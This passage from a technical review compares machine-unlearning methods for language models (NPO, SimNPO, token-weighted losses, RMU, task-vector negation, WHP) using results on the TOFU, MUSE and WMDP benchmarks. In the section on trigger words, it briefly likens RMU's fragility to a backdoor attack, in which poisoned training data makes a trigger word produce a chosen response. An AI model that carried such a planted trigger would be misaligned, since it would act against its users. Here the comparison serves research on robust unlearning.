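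In one test, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the TOFU retain set and half of the 5 percent forget set, then used NPO to remove both halves. Forget quality was 0.00 on the half the model had memorized and 0.47 on the half it had not been trained on. The set-up is artificial, since nobody needs to delete data that a model never learned, but real forget sets do mix well-memorized passages with barely memorized ones.

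Answer length creates a similar imbalance. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a long answer produces a larger gradient and its r falls faster. On the ordinary 5 percent split, NPO scored 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. The short and long answers may differ in other ways, so Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small model trained on artificial sequences of 5 and 20 symbols. NPO again did worse on the short sequences, which it could forget only by doing more damage to performance on the retained data.

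They also object to how NPO behaves at the start of training. The current model and the reference are identical at that point, so every weight is 1 and the first updates are plain gradient ascent. In their runs, NPO lost more utility in the early passes than their own method did.

Simply setting the reference probability to zero in the weight would make the weight constant and bring gradient ascent back. Their method, SimNPO, instead replaces the ratio r with the typical probability of a token in the answer. If |y| is the number of tokens, this is the geometric mean q = π_θ(y|x)^(1/|y|). The loss and its gradient are

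$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + q^{\beta}\right), \qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^{\beta}}{1+q^{\beta}}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

With β at 2.5, which is within the range they searched on TOFU, the middle factor is 0.87 for an answer with an average token probability of 0.9 and 0.006 for one with an average of 0.1. From the first step, well-memorized answers therefore get most of the push. The full version also has a margin γ, but they found that raising it above zero lowered utility and left it at zero by default.

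Part of SimNPO's advantage comes from length normalization rather than the bound. As β goes to zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each answer's update divided by the answer's length. Fan and colleagues tested this unbounded version with retain training, and its forget quality was much better than ordinary GradDiff's.

### One method in all three settings

Fan and colleagues ran SimNPO on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, which is the clearest case of one group testing a single method in all three settings. NPO and SimNPO both included training on retain data.

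| | Original model | Retrained model | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 5% split: forget quality | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU, 5% split: utility | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| MUSE news: verbatim memorization | 58.3 | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| MUSE news: knowledge memorization | 62.9 | 33.3 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
| MUSE news: privacy leakage (%) | −98.7 | 0 | 108.9 | 72.9 |
| MUSE news: utility | 54.3 | 53.8 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
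| MUSE books: utility | 67.0 | 74.5 | 23.7 | 48.3 |
| WMDP biology accuracy (%) | 65 | n/a | 26 | 26 |
| MMLU accuracy after WMDP unlearning (%) | 59 | n/a | 44 | 48 |

On TOFU, SimNPO comes close to the retrained model by the benchmark's own test. On the 10 percent split, it scored 0.45 on forget quality and 0.62 on utility, compared with 0.29 and 0.55 for NPO. Some answers were still bad. When asked about one author's writing style, both unlearned models repeated the word "running".

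SimNPO did worse on the news articles. The unlearned model reproduced far less of their wording than the retrained model did, but answered more questions about their contents. Its privacy-leakage score was far outside the accepted band, in the direction of over-unlearning. On the books, both memorization scores fell to zero and the leakage score was −19.8 percent, in the direction of under-unlearning.

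The comparison on MUSE also favors SimNPO, because Fan and colleagues searched over its settings and kept the best pass but ran the other methods with the benchmark's existing settings. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, got a very different result from SimNPO on the news articles, also with retain training. Verbatim memorization was still 35.3 and privacy leakage was −97.2 percent, almost as bad as before unlearning. The two groups found that SimNPO failed the privacy test in opposite directions on the same data, so the choice of settings evidently matters at least as much as the loss.

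No public implementation of NPO existed for WMDP, so Fan and colleagues adapted the TOFU code. They trained Zephyr-7B on biology texts for 125 steps. NPO and SimNPO both lowered its WMDP accuracy almost to chance, but SimNPO removed about a third of the model's margin above chance on MMLU, and NPO removed more than two-fifths. Representation misdirection (RMU), a method designed for this benchmark that disrupts a model's internal activations, left WMDP accuracy at 32 percent and MMLU accuracy at 57 percent. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference in damage to RMU changing only three layers, while NPO and SimNPO changed the whole model. That is plausible, but a fair test would restrict all three methods to the same layers.

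A bounded loss can thus suppress hazardous knowledge about as thoroughly as the benchmark can measure. But a developer would have trouble accepting the drop in utility, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge is most evident when the target is knowledge or a capability.

### Weighting tokens one by one

NPO and SimNPO give every token in an answer the same weight. In "She was born in Lisbon in 1961", only "Lisbon" and "1961" carry the private facts, and making "was born in" unlikely harms the model's English. Equal weighting can also make NPO stop too early. If the probabilities of ten ordinary words each fall by a factor of e⁵, the probability ratio r reaches e⁻⁵⁰ and NPO almost stops, even if the probability of "Lisbon" hasn't changed.

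Wang and colleagues found that NPO tended to give more weight to examples whose updates did little harm to other data, which partly explains why it preserves utility. But those examples also contributed less to forgetting, and NPO gave little weight to some examples whose updates would have been both safe and useful. Applying NPO's formula to each token separately, a version they call TNPO, worked better. The probability-weighted ascent described earlier, which they call weighted gradient ascent (WGA), also outperformed NPO.

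One comparison on TOFU's 10 percent split with Llama-2-7B measured how much of an answer the model could complete when given its opening. For the authors to be forgotten, the score was 0.83 before unlearning, 0.14 after NPO, 0.03 after WGA and 0.02 after TNPO. For the retained authors, it fell from 0.83 to 0.13 with NPO, 0.66 with WGA and 0.45 with TNPO. None of the three methods passed the comparison with the retrained model, although NPO had passed in Zhang and colleagues' runs, which used different settings.

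The successors of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in what determines the weight:

| Method | What determines a token's weight |
|---|---|
| WGA | Its current probability |
| TNPO | Its current probability relative to the original |
| SatImp | An importance score based on the model's confidence in the correct token |
| Entropy weighting (ETW) | How uncertain the model is about what comes next |
| Attribution | How much the token matters to the knowledge in question |
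| Targeted preference optimization (TPO) | Whether a separate language model marks the word as unwanted |
| ATWU | A score learned during unlearning |

*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), which introduced entropy weighting, reports that the pattern of entropy weights stays much the same throughout unlearning, whereas weights like WGA's necessarily change as the probabilities fall. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) uses attribution scores either to select a few tokens and ignore the rest or to scale every token's update, and it applies them to gradient ascent, WGA, NPO and RMU.

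*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) selects which tokens to unlearn without relying on outside judgment. It treats a token as specific to the forget set if the model can unlearn it without getting worse on the retain set. Its method, ATWU, alternates between updating the model and updating a simple scorer, which scores each token from the model's internal state. The scorer starts by giving every token a score of one half and learns to select those whose removal conflicts least with the retain loss. A penalty keeps the share of selected tokens near a chosen level, because the scorer could otherwise select nothing. Against human-style labels of the relevant words on TOFU, ATWU's ranking scored 75 and WGA's weights scored 33, where 50 is random.

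WGA nevertheless works, and Yüce and colleagues found out why by separating the choice of tokens from the choice of loss. They used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU's 10 percent split. Another language model graded answers to reworded questions, and the net score was the percentage of forget-set performance removed minus the percentage of retain-set performance lost.

| Token weights | Loss | Net score |
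|---|---|---|
| True labels | Gradient ascent | 39.5 |
| None | WGA | 41.5 |
| True labels | Bounded | 86.2 |
| Learned (ATWU) | Gradient ascent | 27.2 |
| Learned (ATWU) | Bounded | 58.5 |
| Learned (ATWU) | Bounded, with the score also in the exponent | 78.1 |

Knowing exactly which tokens to remove helped slightly less than using a loss that fades as the model forgets them. Combining the two helped far more than either alone. These are single runs, but the gaps are large.

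### Stopping too early, or collapsing late

One objection to bounded losses is that their gradient shrinks before the model has forgotten the knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that NPO's weight dropped quickly from 1 toward 0 and that it forgot less than gradient ascent. Yüce and colleagues ran the graded test on TOFU's 10 percent split with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They found that NPO removed only 48 percent of the model's performance on the forgotten authors, compared with 69 percent for SimNPO and 95 percent for ATWU.

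Zhang and colleagues argue that deletion calls for a moderate change, because a retrained model would still answer fluently. That argument holds where the retrained model is the standard, but it doesn't help someone who finds that a reworded question still brings out the deleted fact. Token weights address that problem better, because a few ordinary words can no longer stop training from suppressing the fact itself. The WMDP results also show that the bound alone does not prevent thorough suppression.

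The other objection is that a bounded loss only postpones the collapse. NPO's loss reaches its floor only when the answer's probability is exactly zero, so training has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues accept that some divergence is "necessary and perhaps unavoidable", and Fan and colleagues concede that SimNPO also depends on divergence. In Zhou and colleagues' runs on TOFU's 5 percent split, apparently without retain training, NPO's utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11 within 60 steps. On MUSE, where they tested NPO both with and without retain training, its utility on the news articles was 42.4 with it and 0 without.

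The MUSE runs without retain training also show a weakness in the privacy score, which a model can pass even when it has no utility left. On the news articles, SimNPO had a leakage of 2.8 percent, inside the accepted band, but a utility of zero. If a model assigns equally low probability to all text, an attacker can't use those probabilities to tell which text it was trained on.

Zhou and colleagues modified NPO in stages to find out why it reduces a model's utility. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words still lost 74 percent of the utility. Training on the remaining words of the same answers slowed the decline but did not stop it. They then examined the logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. A token's probability falls if its own logit falls or if other tokens' logits rise, and NPO permits both. Their TPO loss lowers only the unwanted token's own logit. It kept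 about 70 percent of the utility on the 10 percent split and had the best forget quality of the methods they compared.

Yüce and colleagues use a loss with an actual stopping point. For a token with probability p, it is

$$p^{\beta}\log p$$

which is lowest at p = e^(−1/β). That is 0.37 with β at 1, 0.14 with β at 0.5 and 0.007 with β at 0.2. Above this probability, training pushes the token down; below it, the gradient changes sign and pushes it back up. A developer can therefore choose how unlikely the token should become, though the right value for deletion still depends on what a retrained model would have predicted.

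A bounded loss on the forget set can still harm the rest of the model. Yüce and colleagues also used the RWKU benchmark to test removing what Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, knew about ten real public figures. NPO reduced performance on retained questions by 39 percent, slightly more than GradDiff did, and removed much less of the target knowledge. ATWU did best overall, but it still reduced retained performance by 23 percent, compared with 3.5 percent on TOFU's invented authors.

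## Representation misdirection, from hazardous knowledge to personal and copyrighted content

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a model's internal state as it reads text, whereas gradient ascent and NPO make unwanted answers less probable in its output. Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024, together with the WMDP benchmark, to remove hazardous knowledge. Other researchers have since applied it to invented authors, novels and news articles, with conflicting results.

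### How RMU works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. RMU disrupts the activations partway up the stack when the input resembles the forget set. The later layers are unchanged, but they no longer receive the usual information.

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a layer in the lower or middle part of the stack, such as the seventh of the 32 in Zephyr-7B.
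2. Draw one random vector with as many entries as an activation, each between 0 and 1, and scale it to length 1. This vector, u, stays fixed for the whole run.
3. Pass forget text through the model and measure how far each token's activation at the chosen layer is from c·u, where c is a positive number that sets the length of the target.
4. Pass retain text through the model and through a frozen copy of the original, and measure how far apart the two sets of activations are.
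5. Adjust the weights of a few layers (three in the usual version), none of them above the chosen one, to reduce both distances.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write the two distances as one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|z_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|z_\theta(x_r) - z_{\text{ref}}(x_r)\big\|^2$$

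Here z_θ(x) is the current model's activation for text x at the chosen layer, z_ref(x) is the original model's, and α_f and α_r are the weights on forgetting and retaining. The retain weight is usually large. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) sets it to 1,200 and c to 6.5. If α_f is 1 and a forget activation is at a squared distance of 50 from its target, moving it all the way to the target lowers the loss by 50. With a retain weight of 1,200, a squared shift of only 0.042 in the retain activations would cancel that reduction. Training therefore favors updates that hardly move the retain activations.

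Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a natural stopping point. The gradient of the forget term with respect to the activation is 2α_f(z_θ − c·u), which shrinks to zero as the activation approaches the target, so the model does not keep drifting after it has forgotten.

RMU's target activations are unrelated to those of a model retrained without the data. A model not trained on a particular biography would still process it as ordinary English, whereas RMU is designed to make the activations on that text abnormal. RMU is therefore better suited to removing hazardous knowledge than to deleting personal or copyrighted text.

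### The original result on hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reprints the published model's scores. Accuracy fell from 44.0 to 28.2 percent on the WMDP cybersecurity questions and from 58.1 to 57.1 percent on MMLU. Li and colleagues reported slightly different starting scores for the same model. RMU thus removed 83 percent of the model's margin above chance in cybersecurity but only 3 percent on MMLU. In Fan and colleagues' test, described earlier, it also removed about 83 percent of the margin in biology. In Tang and Khanna's own cybersecurity runs, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO lowered MMLU accuracy by between 5 and 10 points.

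The loss on MMLU is small partly because the score averages accuracy across subjects. Ataee and Triantafillou applied RMU to Meta's newer Llama-3.1-8B and separately measured its accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to the target (virology, college biology and computer security). The model lost 48 percent of its accuracy on the WMDP questions, where a fall to chance would have been about 55 percent, and 28 percent on the neighboring MMLU subjects.

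Perplexity showed the same pattern. It rose about 10,000-fold on the forget texts and about 100-fold on harmless texts from the same fields. It did not change on Wikitext, so a developer who checked only general text would have missed the damage.

### Conflicting results on the fictitious authors

In 2026, three groups published very different RMU results for TOFU's 10 percent split, even though all three used OpenUnlearning, a shared software package for running unlearning tests.

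*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) used RMU as a baseline and found that it forgot too little. Before unlearning, the model gave the correct answers about the forgotten authors an average probability of 0.88. RMU lowered this to 0.61, compared with 0.12 for a retrained model. Even with this limited forgetting, word overlap with the correct answers about the retained authors fell from 0.79 to 0.61.

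Tang and Khanna found the opposite. In both of their models, RMU lowered the probability of the correct answers to less than 0.003. Word overlap was 0.04 in the larger model and 0.11 in the smaller, compared with 0.38 for Batorski and Swoboda's retrained model. The answers therefore overlapped much less with the correct ones than a fluent wrong guess would, and the model failed the comparison with the retrained reference by a very large margin. Its privacy-leakage score was about +63 percent, a sign of over-unlearning, but utility was still good.

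Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested unlearning methods on all three TOFU splits. RMU's forget quality was 0.77 on the 1 percent split, 0.47 on the 5 percent split and 0.58 on the 10 percent split, while NPO's stayed above 0.9. They describe RMU's forgetting as less consistent than that of the other methods that change the model's weights.

| RMU on TOFU's 10% split | Batorski and Swoboda | Gupta and colleagues | Tang and Khanna | Tang and Khanna |
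|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of Llama model | 1B | 3B | 3B | 8B |
| Probability of correct answer | 0.61 | n/a | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Word overlap with correct answer | 0.50 | n/a | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Forget quality | n/a | 0.58 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Privacy leakage (%) | n/a | +15 | +63 | +64 |
| Model utility | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The variation that Gupta and colleagues found matters less than it seems to. All three scores are p-values far above the 0.05 threshold. They correspond to maximum gaps of about 0.15, 0.085 and 0.055 between the two truth-ratio curves, so the model came closer to the reference as the forget set grew. Even if both sets of truth ratios came from the same distribution, the p-value could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.47 and 0.77 are therefore both consistent with success, and which one is higher matters very little.

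The same runs had less favorable privacy scores of −30 percent on the smallest split, −10 percent on the middle one and +15 percent on the largest. RMU thus went from under-unlearning to over-unlearning as the forget set grew, and none of the scores fell within the ±5 percent that MUSE accepts.

The most informative comparison is between the two models with three billion parameters. The split and the evaluation software were the same, yet one forget-quality score was 0.58 and the other was 5 × 10⁻¹³. Both groups also used the same TOFU texts, so the difference must come from the starting models or the training, although something about those texts may still make RMU hard to tune. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their own starting model, and their utility scores are lower for every method, not just RMU. Tang and Khanna list the settings for the five other methods they ran but not for RMU,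 so it is hard to narrow down the cause.

### Books and news

Tang and Khanna also ran RMU on both parts of MUSE. The table compares their results with scores for the original and retrained models from Fan and colleagues and from Batorski and Swoboda.

| | Original model | Retrained model | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: verbatim memorization | 58.3 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| News: knowledge memorization | 62.9 | 33.3 | 51.1 |
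| News: privacy leakage (%) | −98.7 | 0 | −99.3 |
| News: utility | 54.3 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| Books: verbatim memorization | 99.6 | 14.3 | 15.7 |
| Books: knowledge memorization | 58.3 | 28.9 | 37.2 |
| Books: privacy leakage (%) | −56.3 | 0 | −55.4 |
| Books: utility | 67.0 | 74.5 | 61.7 |

The comparison for the books is approximate because Tang and Khanna name Llama-2-7B as their base model, while Batorski and Swoboda's figures are for a different model of the same size.

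RMU did fairly well at preventing the copying that publishers object to. The model reproduced the novels and articles only slightly more than a retrained model would, and it lost 5 to 8 points of utility. But it still answered many questions about the articles, and the privacy scores hardly changed for either the books or the news. The score was better for the books (−55 percent) than for the news (−99 percent), but the original model already scored −56 percent on the books.

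A membership test can still detect that a model was trained on a text after the model stops reciting it, because the test compares the model's loss on the forget texts with its loss on similar unseen texts. If RMU raised both losses by about the same amount, the score would stay the same. That is plausible, since RMU targets everything that resembles the forget set, but Tang and Khanna did not test it.

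The five other methods in the same study also failed this test, scoring between −88 and −100 percent on the news articles. One of them, SimNPO, scored +73 percent in Fan and colleagues' runs. The study's settings apparently led to under-unlearning on news in general, so RMU's score of −99 percent is weak evidence of a flaw specific to RMU.

### Why the results vary

One possible reason for RMU's trouble with TOFU is that the forget and retain texts are nearly alike. In the original WMDP experiment, RMU had to separate virology papers from general encyclopedia articles, whereas in TOFU it has to separate questions about 20 invented authors from questions of the same form about 180 others.

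A simplified case shows why this is harder. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. RMU needs to shift the output for a forget input x_f by a vector t without shifting the output for a retain input x_r. The smallest change to W that does both has size

$$\|\Delta W\| = \frac{\|t\|}{\|x_f\|\,\sin\varphi}$$

where φ is the angle between the two inputs. If they are at right angles, sin φ is 1. If their cosine similarity is 0.99, sin φ is 0.14 and the change must be seven times larger. With a heavy retain weight and a limited number of steps, training may achieve only part of the shift and disturb the retained text as well. That would fit what Batorski and Swoboda found.

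Some evidence supports the premise. Ataee and Triantafillou used a separate language model to measure how similar the texts are in meaning. TOFU's forget questions had an average similarity of 0.24 to the retained questions and 0.04 to Wikitext. WMDP's forget texts had an average similarity of 0.10 to harmless texts from the same fields and 0.001 to Wikitext. Ataee and Triantafillou warn against comparing the figures between benchmarks, because writing style and length affect them. Within each benchmark, though, general text is clearly easier than related text to tell apart from the forget set.

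Tang and Khanna tested whether unlearning is easier when a model first learns to separate the forget questions from the retained ones. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model for five passes to push its activations on TOFU's forget questions away from those on the retained questions, with no loss that rewarded forgetting. They then ran ordinary SimNPO or NPO for ten passes. To rule out a benefit from extra training alone, they compared the results with 15 passes of the same methods from the usual starting point. With the separation step, the combined score for forgetting and utility rose from 0.734 to 0.771 for SimNPO and from 0.654 to 0.704 for NPO.

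This is good evidence that overlapping activations make unlearning harder on TOFU, but it comes from two methods that act on the output. Tang and Khanna did not try their approach with RMU because the two objectives might conflict. Theirs pushes forget activations away from the retained ones, while RMU's pushes them toward a random point.

Another possible explanation is that short answers give RMU too few tokens to steer. The 400 answers in the 10 percent split would total about 20,000 tokens if each had 50. Ataee and Triantafillou's WMDP runs could use up to about a million tokens (500 batches of four passages, of up to 512 tokens each). No experiment directly supports this explanation, and two results count against it. Tang and Khanna's RMU runs had an extreme effect on the same short answers, so the shortage of tokens did not prevent strong forgetting. RMU also left much of the knowledge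 in the news articles intact, although those texts are much longer.

The best-supported explanation is that the layer and the target length c suit one model and not another. Li and colleagues chose these values by searching for what worked best on their own models. Ataee and Triantafillou applied RMU to WMDP with the same target length, retain weight and learning rate on four models. To measure the model's sensitivity to each weight they had changed, they computed the gradient of the loss on a given body of text with respect to that weight, squared it, and averaged it over passages. Their score is the percentage by which the list of sensitivities changed during unlearning.

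| Change in sensitivity after RMU (%) | Forget texts | Related harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | over 20 | over 20 |

The same settings thus had a large effect on Zephyr-7B and almost none on Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Perplexity on the forget texts also barely changed in the Qwen model. The score measures change rather than forgetting, and Ataee and Triantafillou loaded only the Qwen model in a compressed 4-bit form, to fit their hardware. They also trained small added matrices throughout the network, whereas standard RMU edits a few layers directly. Even so, the contrast among the three smaller models is enough to show that a developer cannot reuse RMU's settings on another model without checking them.

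Differences in tuning would also explain how RMU could do too little in one TOFU study and too much in another. But no group ran a range of RMU settings on the same TOFU model, so this explanation is unproven. Overlap between the texts may also narrow the range of settings that work.

### Matching the target to the activation

A fixed target length is a problem because activations vary in length. If c is 6.5, the target is longer than an activation of length 2 but shorter than one of length 10. Earlier experiments also found that RMU needs a larger c when it acts on a deeper layer. Adaptive RMU, an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers as the 2025 study by Dang and colleagues, sets the target length separately for each forget text:

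$$\text{target} = \beta\,\big\|z_{\text{ref}}(x_f)\big\|\,u$$

If β is 3, an activation of length 2 gets a target of length 6, and one of length 10 gets a target of length 30. The developer still has to choose β, but its meaning no longer depends on the length of a particular model's activations.

Ataee and Triantafillou's runs on the Qwen model are a fairly clean test because plain and adaptive RMU used the same learning rate and retain weight. Plain RMU raised perplexity on the forget texts by at most 35 percent, while adaptive RMU raised it about a thousandfold. Plain RMU's fixed target was evidently one reason it had so little effect on that model.

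A stronger push is not necessarily more selective. On Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive RMU removed 54 percent of the accuracy on hazardous questions, compared with 48 percent for plain RMU, but it also removed 49 percent of the accuracy on neighboring subjects, compared with 28 percent. Most of the extra loss was therefore in knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

Dang and colleagues also tried a variant called random steering vectors (RSV), in which the target is the original activation plus a random vector of fixed length. A short vector keeps the target near the activation. With the settings that Ataee and Triantafillou chose, RSV changed Zephyr-7B substantially but had almost no effect on the other three models.

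### Harmless questions that contain a forget-set word

RMU responds to text that resembles the forget set, and a single word can be enough to trigger it. Dang and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP biology papers. The new answer usually had nothing to do with the subject, so the questions should, if anything, have become easier.

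Zephyr-7B models unlearned with RMU nevertheless had 19 percent lower accuracy on these questions than the original model. The drop was 30 percent for adaptive RMU and 21 percent for random steering vectors. For NPO, SimNPO and DPO, it ranged from 28 to 58 percent, depending on the method and the retain loss. All the methods tested therefore had this weakness, and RMU was the least affected.

Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons a model's training data so that a trigger word produces a chosen response. In RMU, the words of the forget set act as triggers and the random target is the response. The reaction to harmless questions is unintended, but the loss doesn't train the model to distinguish a question about engineering a virus from a history question that mentions one.

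Their analysis treats the trigger word as random noise added to the activation, with variance η in each direction. To a first approximation, the model's output then shifts by a random amount

$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; \eta\, J^{\top} J\big)$$

where J measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the activation. More noise at the chosen layer means more random error in the output, so a longer target should make the model more fragile. Their experiments agree. With the layer fixed at the seventh, accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as c or β increased. Since deeper layers need longer targets, they recommend acting on an early layer.

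The noise assumption is a simplification. RMU pushes all forget text toward the same point, so the disturbances should have a preferred direction. Dang and colleagues support the assumption by showing that the disturbances look roughly like a bell curve around zero when projected onto their two main directions of variation.

Their proposed repair, random noise augmentation (RNA), adds a little noise to the original model's activations on retain texts during training. Each time an activation is computed, RNA adds a fresh random vector δ with variance ν in each direction, and the unlearned model has to match the noisy version. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those caused by trigger words. RNA requires no extra pass through the model.

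For RMU, the effect of this change is subtler than it sounds. The retain loss is a squared distance, so the noise averages out:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big\|z_\theta - (z_{\text{ref}} + \delta)\big\|^2 = \big\|z_\theta - z_{\text{ref}}\big\|^2 + \nu d$$

where d is the number of entries in an activation. The last term is a constant, so the average update is the same as before. Any benefit for RMU must come from the random variation between individual updates.

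Dang and colleagues also derive an approximate probability that the trigger word no longer raises the repaired model's loss:

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1 + \frac{\|g_{\text{trigger}}\|}{\|g\|}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

The two g terms are the gradients of the loss with respect to the activation, with and without the trigger word. If the gradients are equally large and the added noise is as strong as the disturbance, the probability is 0.35. Quadrupling ν raises it to 0.42. The probability can never exceed one half, even though the paper presents the result as a theoretical guarantee.

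The repair helped RMU less than it helped most of the other methods. It restored 34 percent of the accuracy that RMU had lost on the altered questions, compared with 82 percent for adaptive RMU and 83 percent for random steering vectors. Scores on the ordinary WMDP and MMLU questions stayed about the same, and RMU's scores on eight other tests of reasoning and knowledge each changed by less than one percentage point. Too much noise lowered accuracy again. Ataee and Triantafillou also tested noisy versions and found that the noise hardly changed how RMU's effect on Llama-3.1-8B was divided between forget texts and related harmless ones.

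These tests of trigger words covered only hazardous knowledge, where many of the distinctive terms are technical and rarely appear in ordinary questions. The problem could be worse with personal data. Besides her name, a forget set about one novelist contains her city, her parents' professions and the names of literary prizes, which can also appear in harmless questions about other people.

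## Task-vector negation and the eight-method test on books and news

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all train a model directly to forget. With task-vector negation, a developer instead trains a copy of the model to know the unwanted material better, records how the weights changed, and moves the original model's weights the opposite way. Ilharco and colleagues proposed this method in 2022, in the same study that found gradient ascent so destructive on toxic comments.

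### How the subtraction works

Let θ be the original weights and θ_ft the weights after fine-tuning on the forget set. The task vector τ is the difference between them, and the unlearned model is the original minus a multiple of it:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta, \qquad \theta_u = \theta - \lambda\tau$$

The basic version in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) sets λ to 1. More often, developers try several values on held-out data and keep the best.

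A toy model has two weights, (2, 3). It scores a fact by multiplying each weight by the matching feature of the fact and adding the results, then turns the score into a probability. The unwanted fact has features (1, 0.1) and a fact worth keeping has features (0, 1), so the two overlap slightly. If fine-tuning on the unwanted fact moves the weights to (5, 3.3), the task vector is the change in weights, (3, 0.3).

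| λ | Weights after subtraction | Probability of unwanted fact | Probability of retained fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3) | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 | (−1, 2.7) | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 2 | (−4, 2.4) | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 10 | (−28, 0) | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.50 |

Unlike gradient ascent, the method cannot keep changing the model indefinitely. Fine-tuning slows down as the copy learns the material, so the task vector has a limited length. The subtraction then moves the model once, by λ times that length, whereas gradient ascent keeps taking full-strength steps. A developer can still choose too large a λ, as the last row shows.

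The subtraction spares other knowledge only if the task vector has little to do with it. For a small change in the weights, the score s of any fact becomes approximately

$$s(\theta - \lambda\tau) \approx s(\theta) - \lambda\,\nabla s(\theta)\cdot\tau$$

so a retained fact is safe if its gradient is at right angles to τ. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, studied this in models that handle images and text. They concluded that task arithmetic works because of "weight disentanglement", meaning roughly that different directions in weight space control different tasks. Nothing in the basic method enforces it, because the method never uses the retain set.

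Developers who fine-tune with a small adapter can do the subtraction with even less work. A common kind of adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds BA, the product of two thin matrices. As the survey *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) explains, replacing B with −B reverses the change, so the model computes with W − BA.

### The original result on toxic comments

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, while perplexity on Wikitext rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent raised perplexity to more than 10 billion.

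Much of negation's advantage over gradient ascent probably comes from letting the developer choose, after training, how far to move the model's weights in a single step. Image experiments suggested that ascent moves the weights in a usable direction but too far.

### Eight methods on books and news

The MUSE benchmark paper, published in July 2024, tested task vectors and seven other unlearning methods on copyrighted text. It used two models with seven billion parameters, one trained on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels. Six of the other methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone, with ordinary training on retain data, or with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retain data (the KL penalty in the tables below). The seventh was a method called Who's Harry Potter (WHP).

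WHP also starts from a copy fine-tuned on the forget set, but it subtracts predictions instead of weights. Whenever the model is about to produce a token, WHP computes

$$p_{\text{unlearned}} = p_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(p_{\text{fine-tuned}} - p_{\text{original}})$$

If the original model assigns "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.6 and the fine-tuned copy assigns it 0.8, the result is 0.4 when α is 1 and 0.2 when α is 2. The original weights never change, so anyone who obtains them still has the full text.

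All the training runs used the same learning rate and batch size and lasted up to ten passes over the forget set. MUSE used utility to decide when to stop training or how large α should be. Training stopped at the first pass where utility fell below the retrained model's, or after the tenth pass if it never did. This rule left little room for forgetting, because the starting model's utility was only 0.2 points above the threshold on the news articles and already 7.6 points below it on the books.

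The results for the news articles were:

| News | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
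| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| WHP | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

And for the novels:

| Books | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
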